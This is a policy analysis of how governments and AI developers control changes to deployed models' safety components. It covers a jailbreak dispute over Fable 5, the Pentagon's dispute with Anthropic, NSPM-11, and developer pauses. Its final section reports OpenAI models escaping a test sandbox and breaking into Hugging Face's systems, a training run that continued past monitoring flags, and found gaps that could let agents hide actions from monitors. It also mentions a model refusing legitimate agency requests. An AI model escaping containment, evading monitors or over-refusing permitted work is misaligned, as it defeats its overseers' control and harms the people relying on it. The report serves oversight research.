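David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order, saying that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks also said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the model. In Axios'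 *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic at first insisted there was no real issue. A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the matter.

The letter did not specify the danger, and Anthropic said in its public reply that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding. It argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can yet make a model impossible to trick. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a transparent process set out in law.

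In its own later tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. These results suggest the technique had given attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They don't show how much more a determined attacker could have obtained from Fable 5, which may have been what worried officials. One told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

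The two accounts could both be true, since Anthropic may have refused to take the model down on Friday afternoon but been willing to improve the classifier later. Nobody has published a record of the calls that would show whether officials offered it time to do so.

The government also used export control law, which is poorly suited to repairs. An export license decides who may receive a product, so Anthropic and the government had to negotiate what would count as an adequate repair. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's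 powers.

### Why an absolute freeze would have been worse

If a rule forbidding every change to a safety component had been in force that June, Anthropic could not have installed the new classifier. It could have satisfied the government only by keeping the model offline until the freeze ended, which would have harmed the people relying on it. According to Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, British lawmakers noted that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline.

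This is a reason to allow exceptions, whether or not the weakness was serious, but it isn't a reason to make them quickly. Anthropic and the government spent more than two weeks on the repair, and nobody has reported that attackers used the weakness in that time. Testing slowly posed no danger because the model was offline.

The illustrative scale of alert levels and changes would have handled the repair reasonably well. It lets a developer replace a classifier if an independent reviewer agrees, and CAISI did much of what such a reviewer would do. But the scale forbids newly retrained weights in an Emergency, and ordinary approval may be too slow during an attack. In either case, the developer needs a way to reduce the danger immediately, and sometimes a faster way to make a repair.

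### Holding the risk down while a repair is tested

Besides patching a model already in use, a developer can restrict it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list possible restrictions in *Deployment corrections*, and borrow a distinction from cybersecurity between containment, which stops an incident from spreading, and remediation, which fixes its cause. For example, a developer could contain an incident by disabling the account of someone designing a pathogen, then remediate it by retraining the model so that it won't help the next person. Remediation takes longer and needs testing to check that the repair hasn't created new problems.

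The paper groups the restrictions by whether they limit users, volume, functions, uses, or the whole model. It gives less detail on when each is enough, so the conditions in the table are partly inferred from its examples.

| Restriction | Can hold the risk down if | Likely to fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Block particular users | A few attackers cause the danger and the developer can identify them | They open new accounts or steal existing ones |
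| Admit only approved users | The attackers are unknown, but the developer knows which customers most need the system | Attackers take over an approved account |
| Limit the number of requests | The harm takes many requests, as in a mass phishing campaign | A single answer is enough, such as the design of a pathogen |
| Switch off a function | The danger depends on one ability, such as running code or browsing the web | The model's written answers are dangerous on their own |
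| Forbid high-stakes uses | The model makes mistakes that matter only in certain settings | Users mean harm and ignore the terms |
| Withdraw the model | Nobody knows the cause, or narrower limits have failed | Customers depend on the model and have nothing to fall back on |

In the paper's invented scenarios, developers choose between limiting access to a model and withdrawing it. In one, users run swarms of AI agents to destabilize a small country's government and steal trade secrets. The developer limits requests per hour for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In another, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the developer can patch them. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected, but withdraws the model because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

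A developer has to prepare the narrower restrictions in advance. The June order formally restricted certain users, but it became a full withdrawal because Anthropic could not tell who those users were. Had Anthropic already verified the nationality of its large business customers, it might have kept some of them connected. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They suggest writing exceptions into service contracts too, so that a promise of constant availability doesn't push a developer to restore a dangerous model early.

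For the grid operator, the vendor could admit only engineers whose identities the operator had confirmed, and could block the assistant from opening documents on the most sensitive equipment. These limits might be enough for several days, unless the attackers were using a confirmed engineer's account. Limiting the number of requests would help less, since an attacker may need only one procedure.

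All of these restrictions assume a hosted deployment. The developer of a static copy can only warn the customer and offer a repair.

### A procedure for emergency changes

If containment isn't enough, the developer needs a quick way to install a repair. O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who may act, testing repairs before restoring service, and reviewing each incident afterwards. Software companies already require senior approval for exceptions to a freeze, and CrowdStrike now releases its updates in stages. The procedure below is an illustration that combines these ideas. Its time limits are invented, and no developer or government has adopted the procedure.

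1. The vendor contains the danger first, using restrictions that the alert level already allows, such as blocking accounts or lowering a classifier's blocking score.
2. The vendor's security officer on duty, or the agency that declared the alert, invokes the procedure. Whoever does so writes down what attackers are doing, what the evidence is, and what harm would probably occur before an ordinary review could finish. Product and sales managers can't invoke it.
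3. The vendor proposes the smallest change that would deal with the weakness. If a lower blocking score is enough, it can't install a new classifier, and it can't add unrelated improvements.
4. A reviewer outside the vendor runs a short set of tests chosen before the alert, and approves or refuses within four hours. If the reviewer doesn't respond, a senior employee who did not work on the repair may approve it for 24 hours. This fallback never applies to a change meant to loosen a safeguard.
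5. The vendor installs the repair for a small share of customers, watches what changes, and then extends it to the rest. It tells operators of essential services before it reaches them.
6. The approval expires after 72 hours unless the reviewer has completed an ordinary review. If it expires, the old version returns with the restrictions from the first step still in place, so that the expiry doesn't reopen the gap.
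7. The vendor keeps the old version ready throughout. It goes back to it, again with the restrictions, if the repair crosses a limit set beforehand, such as blocking more than 2 percent of a customer's legitimate questions.
8. Within 14 days, someone who took no part in the decision compares the written justification with the logs and publishes the result.

The second step is to authorize people who are awake at the time to act. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a model misbehaves overnight while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The leader of the security team shuts it down without asking them, because the company's written plan allows it. Toyota uses the same principle in its factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

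Restarting a system should require more approval than stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues describe how drug companies paused trials of Covid-19 treatments and vaccines when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the product had caused the illness. An independent safety board then investigated and recommended whether to continue, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume one of its trials. For an AI system, a similar rule would let one officer impose restrictions alone but require a second person, preferably an outsider, to approve deploying a repair or lifting the restrictions.

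On the August night, the vendor would restrict the assistant to confirmed engineers and invoke the procedure at, say, 10 p.m. By 2 a.m. the reviewer would have tested the new classifier on recent attacks and on the grid operator's past questions. The vendor could then install it for a few other customers first. The operator's engineers would keep the old classifier until morning, while the restriction on accounts protected them, and would learn about the new one before they had to rely on it.

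### If every change becomes an emergency

One objection to allowing urgent repairs is that a vendor in a hurry will call every change an emergency. The vendor writes the justification, knows more about its system than the reviewer does, and avoids a delay if the request is approved. A reviewer who has four hours to decide and is reading a frightening description of an attack will rarely want to be responsible for refusing.

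The expiry removes much of the advantage of labeling routine changes as emergencies. Suppose a vendor wants to make ten changes during a 14-day alert, and only one is urgent. If an emergency label exempted a change from review, the vendor would have a reason to label all ten. Under the procedure, each of the nine routine changes would still need an ordinary review within 72 hours, plus a written justification and a published report. For most of these changes, a three-day head start would not be worth the extra work. It might be worth it for a change that brings in money or stops customers from complaining, so false claims found in the later review also need to be penalized. A vendor that made one could lose the right to approve its own repairs when the reviewer doesn't respond.

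Limiting the number of emergency changes would be simpler but more dangerous. Attackers who find one weakness often look for similar ones, so real emergencies may occur close together, and a vendor that had reached the limit would have to leave any further weaknesses unfixed.

A shared measure of severity would help more, because a freeze could then reserve emergency changes for weaknesses above a set score. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting such a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each reported way around a safeguard on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could discover it. For the most severe class, such as a technique that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it would begin installing preliminary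 protections as soon as it confirmed the severity.

Anthropic and officials would probably have disagreed about the scores in the June case. Anthropic would have scored the first criterion low, because weaker models could do the same work, and officials might have scored it high. Someone other than the vendor would therefore need to do the scoring, or at least check it.

In June, the government claimed there was an emergency, while Anthropic thought the finding was minor. A developer can have good reasons for that view, but it also has a commercial interest in it, since admitting to an emergency may mean taking a popular product offline. The objection about false emergencies overlooks the risk that a developer will understate a real one. The second step therefore lets the agency, as well as the vendor, invoke the procedure, although an agency can also exaggerate.

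### What a government should have to show

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would require more of the government before it acts. She proposes a process based on how software companies already handle reported flaws. Officials would describe the weakness to the developer confidentially and in writing, and the developer would have a fixed period to repair its safeguards and verify the repair. The government could go further only if this failed, and would begin with limited steps, such as requiring extra safeguards around one behavior or restricting access to vetted users. Developers could appeal. She points out that the government accepted a limited measure when it let about 100 vetted American institutions use Mythos 5.

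She would also make the government show that the ability in question is not already available from foreign models or from models with published weights. If it is available, a restriction adds no security and pushes users toward systems that no American authority can patch or switch off. This requirement is sensible but hard to meet overnight, because officials would have to try the same task on many other models. It could also weaken protection over time, because once several developers had released models with a dangerous ability, officials could no longer restrict any of them for having it.

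A fixed repair period suits a weakness that researchers find before attackers do. If attackers are already using it, the developer should contain the danger while the period runs. Maldonado allows for faster action where there is a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but does not say who would decide whether the risk is credible. In the June case, the White House was closely involved, but other departments did not formally review the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

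Members of Congress have proposed clearer powers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Orders would have to be proportionate, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, so officials might first tell a company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one ability. The company would carry out the order itself and confirm it had done so, and officials could check with audits and inspections. Defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November,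 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Neither bill clearly covers a case like Fable 5. The Kill Switch Act mainly covers systems that escape human control, for example by sabotaging a shutdown instruction or altering their own safety restrictions. A person tricking a model into helping with an attack would probably not count. Whether a narrow weakness is an "imminent catastrophic risk" is the same question Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

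A freeze could also conflict with bills such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which lists moving an operation to "an earlier version" of the technology as a possible measure. A ban on all changes would forbid this rollback. Any freeze would have to give way to an order to roll back.

A third bill could delay repairs even when no freeze is in effect. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency evaluate powerful models before release and again before developers deploy versions with "substantial modifications". The evaluation period would be 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If a new classifier counted as a substantial modification, the first 30 days alone would be longer than the suspension of Fable 5. Congress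 could avoid this delay by exempting urgent repairs, or by letting developers install them before submitting them for evaluation.

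## Government limits on a vendor's right to modify AI systems

The bills before Congress would apply to AI developers whether or not they sell to the government. But so far, the American government has tried to control changes to AI systems mainly as a customer. In June 2026, President Trump told national security agencies to ensure that no vendor could, without the government's approval, materially modify an AI system that the agencies' missions depend on. His order followed months of argument over whether Anthropic could alter its Claude models while the military was using them.

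### The fear that Anthropic would alter Claude during a war

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. It refused, so Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems.

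In a four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasons, under secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during a military operation. He also worried that Claude would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. In a court filing that March, government lawyers warned that Anthropic might "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during operations. One of them, Eric Hamilton, told a judge he feared the company would "manipulate the software" if it objected to what the military was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. The military was relying on Claude at the time. The Examiner cites a Washington Post report that Claude helped identify and rank targets in Iran, where American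 forces struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

Anthropic replied in April that it had no way to see, control or shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. It gave more detail in its evidence in the California case. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a version for national security work, as a static deployment, which means that Anthropic cannot open the model, change it or read what users type after handing it over. Anthropic also cannot patch the model piece by piece, and has to train a new one to replace it. Before using a replacement, the Pentagon and the companies that run its cloud services test it on prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with human ones. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything,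 and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

The government offered no evidence against any of this. By the August ruling, it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon could keep its tested copy for as long as it liked, so it already had much of the protection a change freeze would offer.

At an appeal hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that even setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, the model would still be unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. He said that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today" and that everyone knew the military would need it. A static copy does not protect the Pentagon against restrictions that a developer trains into the next version. The Pentagon can reject that version,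 but then it has to keep using an older model while its adversaries get better ones. It can also test for unwanted refusals, although tests would probably miss some that appear only in rare situations.

Judge Karen Henderson, on the same panel, saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department".

### Two courts and two definitions of a supply chain risk

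The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that this covers covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. She cited an email as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

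On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second law, which covers "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's reasons don't matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law in her case required a bad motive.

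The September ruling could affect any vendor that updates its software. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns government contractors that a developer able to push updates to an application could now count as a supply chain risk, because an update might "manipulate" it. This is a prediction by lawyers about future cases, since the court ruled on Anthropic's training, not on updates. If they are right, the grid operator's vendor could be excluded from military work because it is able to repair its product, for example by replacing the misuse classifier, even if it never does so. Henderson, who dissented, would have limited "manipulate" to deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, officials could exclude any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions they dislike.

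Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not stop other agencies from using Claude.

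### Memorandum 11, phrase by phrase

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, after the May hearing and before either ruling. One sentence in section 2(c) addresses the fear that a vendor might interfere with a system in use.

National security agencies must act "through contractual clauses or other means". The duty falls on the agencies, so a vendor is bound only if it signs a contract that includes the duty. The "other means" could be technical, such as running a static copy of the AI system on servers the vendor cannot access.

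The sentence applies to any "commercial entity or adversary", which includes the developer and any company that hosts the developer's model or builds it into a product. It does not restrict the government's own changes, so an agency with the technical means could remove a safeguard without asking anyone.

Agencies must make sure that no such company "possesses the capability" to interfere. A vendor could therefore fall short by being able to change a system, even if it never does. The memorandum accepts contracts as a way to comply, although a contractual promise not to make changes would leave that capability in place. An agency that read "capability" literally could hardly use any system hosted on the vendor's servers, while one that read it more loosely could accept the promise.

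The vendor must not be able to prevent use of the system, to "disable or degrade" it, or to "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether the condition about knowledge and approval applies to the whole list or only to modification. If it applies only to modification, a vendor cannot have a kill switch, even one the government has approved for use if the model misbehaves. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies the approval condition to all of these acts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also reads the sentence this way, as a ban on kill switches that lack the government's knowledge and approval.

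The fact sheet is stricter in two other respects. It leaves out "materially", so it would cover even trivial changes, and it requires "prior approval", where the memorandum requires only "approval". Under the fact sheet, a vendor could not install an urgent repair at night and ask for approval in the morning. The memorandum's wording might allow that, though an official could reasonably argue that approval normally comes first.

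The rule protects systems that American personnel "depend on for their missions". The memorandum doesn't say who decides whether personnel depend on a system, or how heavily they must rely on it for the rule to apply. A model that helps choose targets clearly qualifies. An assistant that finds maintenance procedures for a military base's power supply might qualify.

### Termination and waivers

Section 3(b) requires agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They can terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors.

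One unapproved repair would probably not amount to a repeated pattern, so a vendor with an urgent fix might install it without waiting for approval, although its contract could impose separate penalties. Because section 2(c) covers a vendor's ability to modify a system and section 3(b) covers its actions, a company that keeps this ability but never uses it might break the policy without giving the government grounds for termination under section 3(b).

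An agency head may grant a waiver of up to one year to keep working with a company that would otherwise lose its contracts. The reasons can include operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency must add safeguards and closer oversight, and its head must personally report the waiver to two presidential assistants within 30 days. According to Breaking Defense, a military news site, the National Security Agency could use a waiver to keep Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which it was using when Trump signed the memorandum.

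These waivers would help little with an urgent repair, because they permit a relationship with a company but don't approve specific changes. A vendor with a waiver would still need approval for a new classifier.

### Three things the memorandum leaves open

Section 6 of the memorandum defines 11 terms, but not "materially modify." Installing retrained weights is surely a material change. It is less clear whether lowering a classifier's blocking threshold is, since that leaves the model unchanged but could stop a military unit from getting an answer it needs. Lawyers have found the EU's term "substantial modification" hard to apply even though it is defined, so agencies will probably interpret "materially modify" in different ways.

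The memorandum states no exception for safety repairs. It defines "AI incident response" to include remediation and recovery, but never uses the term outside the definitions. It also sets no deadline for answering a vendor's request to repair a fault, and names no official who could approve a repair at night.

The limit is also permanent, and it is equally strict in peacetime and during an attack, whatever the alert level. Unlike a temporary freeze, it doesn't require anyone to declare a crisis, and it lets both sides practice the approval process in calm periods. But an approval process designed for calm periods may be too slow in a crisis.

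Suppose a military base uses the same assistant as the grid operator in the hypothetical case. On the August night, the vendor can install its new classifier for the grid operator without telling anyone. Before installing it for the base, the vendor must decide whether the change is material and find an official who can approve it. If the vendor serves both customers from one system, it must either make the grid operator wait for the military's answer or set up a second version. A rule meant for the military could therefore delay repairs for civilians who have no say in it.

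Later policies could settle some of these questions. The memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and for a general policy on AI in national security systems. By 3 October, agencies were to have a joint strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing AI systems. None of these documents appears to be public as of late November 2026. Some may never be published, because the plans include a classified annex and allow agencies to publish their test methods only where appropriate.

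The Pentagon has since published related rules, but they deal with other matters. Guidance that took effect on 8 September requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions in the department's software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used. A memo of 20 October gives contracting staff templates for enforcing the administration's rules on "ideological neutrality" in AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Under the White House policy behind these templates, a vendor using another company's model may have to disclose the classifiers, system prompts and filters it adds. An agency would then know which safety components it has, but would not control changes to them.

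### Notice of changes in civilian contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's civilian purchasing, has taken a milder approach. In March 2026 it proposed a contract clause that would have required vendors to keep the old version of a model available alongside the new one for 30 days after a major version change and 15 days after a minor one. It revised the draft in June and issued a final clause on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), and requires vendors, among other things, to notify the government of model changes.

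The clause applies when the GSA buys a large language model, or a product in which one is an important feature, and the model will receive or produce government data. It excludes products in which the model is only incidental. Contractors must meet its terms even when another company controls the model, so they may depend on that company to tell them about changes. Some may struggle to comply, because when Chauvin and colleagues asked companies about suspected changes, the companies gave no details.

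An overlap is more useful than notice alone because a customer who can still use the old version has time to compare the two, and can switch back if the new one blocks legitimate work. But if the vendor replaces a classifier because attackers have learned to get past it, keeping the old one available for 15 days gives them 15 more days to exploit it. An overlap rule would therefore need to exempt updates that fix known weaknesses, or restrict the old version to customers whose identities the vendor has confirmed.

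### Who should have the last word on a change

Soldiers who have learned what a system can do may have no time during an operation to find out that it now behaves differently. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. In his view, this gave a private company a role in approving military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, officers would have good reason to object to needing a vendor's permission during a battle, even if the vendor almost always gave it.

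Supporters of the Pentagon also argue that elected leaders should control how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court gave weight to a similar concern in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

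These are good reasons to tell the government about changes and let it postpone them, but weaker reasons to let it postpone repairs indefinitely. The developer usually learns of a fault first, because it hears from many customers and from researchers who study its models. Its other customers receive the repair, while a static copy in a military system keeps the fault until an official approves a replacement. If the fault becomes public before then, attackers can try to exploit it in copies that still have it. Even if no fault becomes public, a copy that passed every test may be easy to circumvent months later.

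Officials have good reason to want security repairs, so they would be more likely to leave a vendor's request unanswered than to refuse it. Cooperation has also worked without a formal rule. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. This fix made the model more permissive for a trusted customer, so the government had no reason to object.

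Changes that restrict what a model will do are harder to handle. Suppose a developer finds that its model misidentifies targets in bad weather, and trains a new version that declines to select targets in those conditions. The developer would call this a repair, but the Pentagon might see it as a new restriction on a lawful operation and keep the old version. The original dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was of this kind. Amodei told the Pentagon that his limits came from what Anthropic knew about its models' weaknesses and that he was not second-guessing military expertise, while Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power". Exempting "safety repairs" from the approval rule would not resolve such a case, because the two sides disagree about whether the change is a repair.

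A government that can approve changes can also block safeguards it dislikes. The two courts disagree on how real this danger is. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the appeals court found that they had acted over the contract alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Memorandum 11 replaced a Biden-era memorandum that came with a framework prohibiting certain uses of AI. Memorandum 11 forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, but it leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for following those rules.

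One compromise, which no agency has adopted, would give the government a fixed time to answer each vendor request to change a system, such as 72 hours for a request to fix a serious weakness. An official who refused a fix would have to give written reasons, which an inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance could read. The military would keep the final decision during an operation but would still have to record any refusal of a safety change.

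### Reaching a developer with no government contract

Memorandum 11 and the GSA clause work only through contracts. A developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through others, could ignore both. Officials would need another legal power to freeze such a developer's safety components. The table lists the powers they have used, threatened to use or proposed.

| Power | What it could do | How contested it is |
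|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation | Exclude a developer's products from military systems and from contractors' work on them | Two courts have ruled differently under two laws, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| Ban on all business between military contractors and a developer | Cut off many of the developer's private customers | Hegseth announced one in February; the government later conceded that no law allowed it |
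| Defense Production Act | Perhaps compel a developer to supply a model on the government's terms | Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but did not |
| Export controls | Restrict who may use a model | The government used them against Fable 5, and a customer sued |
| New legislation | Suspend or restrict a developer's work in an emergency | Congress has not passed the bills |

No existing power clearly allows the government to order a developer to leave a component unchanged. A supply chain designation can put financial pressure on a company, but the company remains free to modify its models for everyone else, and it could accept the exclusion to keep that freedom. Export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but they did not stop it from changing the model's safeguards.

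The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, comes closer. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to fill them ahead of other orders. At the February meeting, Hegseth warned that he might use it to make Anthropic provide Claude without its two limits. To use it for a freeze, the government would have to argue that it can demand the same version of a model for as long as it needs it. Even if a court agreed, the order might cover only the copy supplied to the government, leaving the developer free to change the copy used by a grid operator or a hospital. No court has ruled on the question in Anthropic's case, because Hegseth chose the supply chain designation instead. Lin cited the threat as evidence against Hegseth, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security only days before he called the company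 a danger.

Lin decided that the government may not punish a company for its opinions, and that it should have given Anthropic notice of its reasons and a chance to answer them before acting. Her ruling doesn't give developers a general right to modify their models, but the requirement of notice and a chance to answer would matter for a sudden freeze. Lin accepted that real urgency can justify acting before a hearing, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it, but she found that officials had shown no such urgency. The appeals court held that a chance to object afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly.

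Under either ruling, the government could probably impose a freeze without a prior hearing if Congress had given it that power and it could prove that waiting would be dangerous. An agency that had just declared an alert and published its evidence could prove this more easily than one enforcing a permanent rule.

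## Restrictions AI developers have placed on themselves

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work, without a government order, because they thought it too dangerous to continue. Like a change freeze, most of these pauses began after something had gone wrong and ended once the company judged that conditions had improved. But they restricted the training and release of models, and both companies remained free to change their safety components.

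### OpenAI's pauses from July to October

The first pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time to decide which were safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, and the tasks often involve tools it could misuse.

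OpenAI continued smaller training runs under stricter controls. It used them to study how its models behaved and to check its safeguards before starting its largest planned run, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The large run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took. A condition like this suits a pause in risky work better than an end date, because the danger comes from the work itself and doesn't pass with time.

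From 7 August, while the large run was still on hold, OpenAI also restricted Astra, this time because of a test result rather than an incident. According to Infosecurity Magazine, staff had to move each paused Astra workload fully to the new protections before it could resume.

The September pause was shorter but covered more. On 20 September, a badly configured filter gave a research model in training limited access to the internet. OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) ("OpenAI strengthens isolation of AIs after improper internet access"), monitoring software flagged the model's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued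 for about two and a half hours more. Staff had expected it to stop automatically and were confused when it didn't.

OpenAI has since built a control that halts further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals model loss-of-control scare"). The control sits in the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

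Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of an isolated environment and closed the previously unknown gaps they found, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* ("OpenAI resumed training its most powerful AI models after disconnecting them from the internet"). About three weeks after the restart, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has closed all of these gaps too.

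### A shelved model and a review at each stage

OpenAI also halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, during the second pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior. On 18 November, OpenAI still listed Astra as a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It had released another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October.

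The November post also explains how OpenAI's new safety reviews fit the three stages: research, use by employees and public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards.

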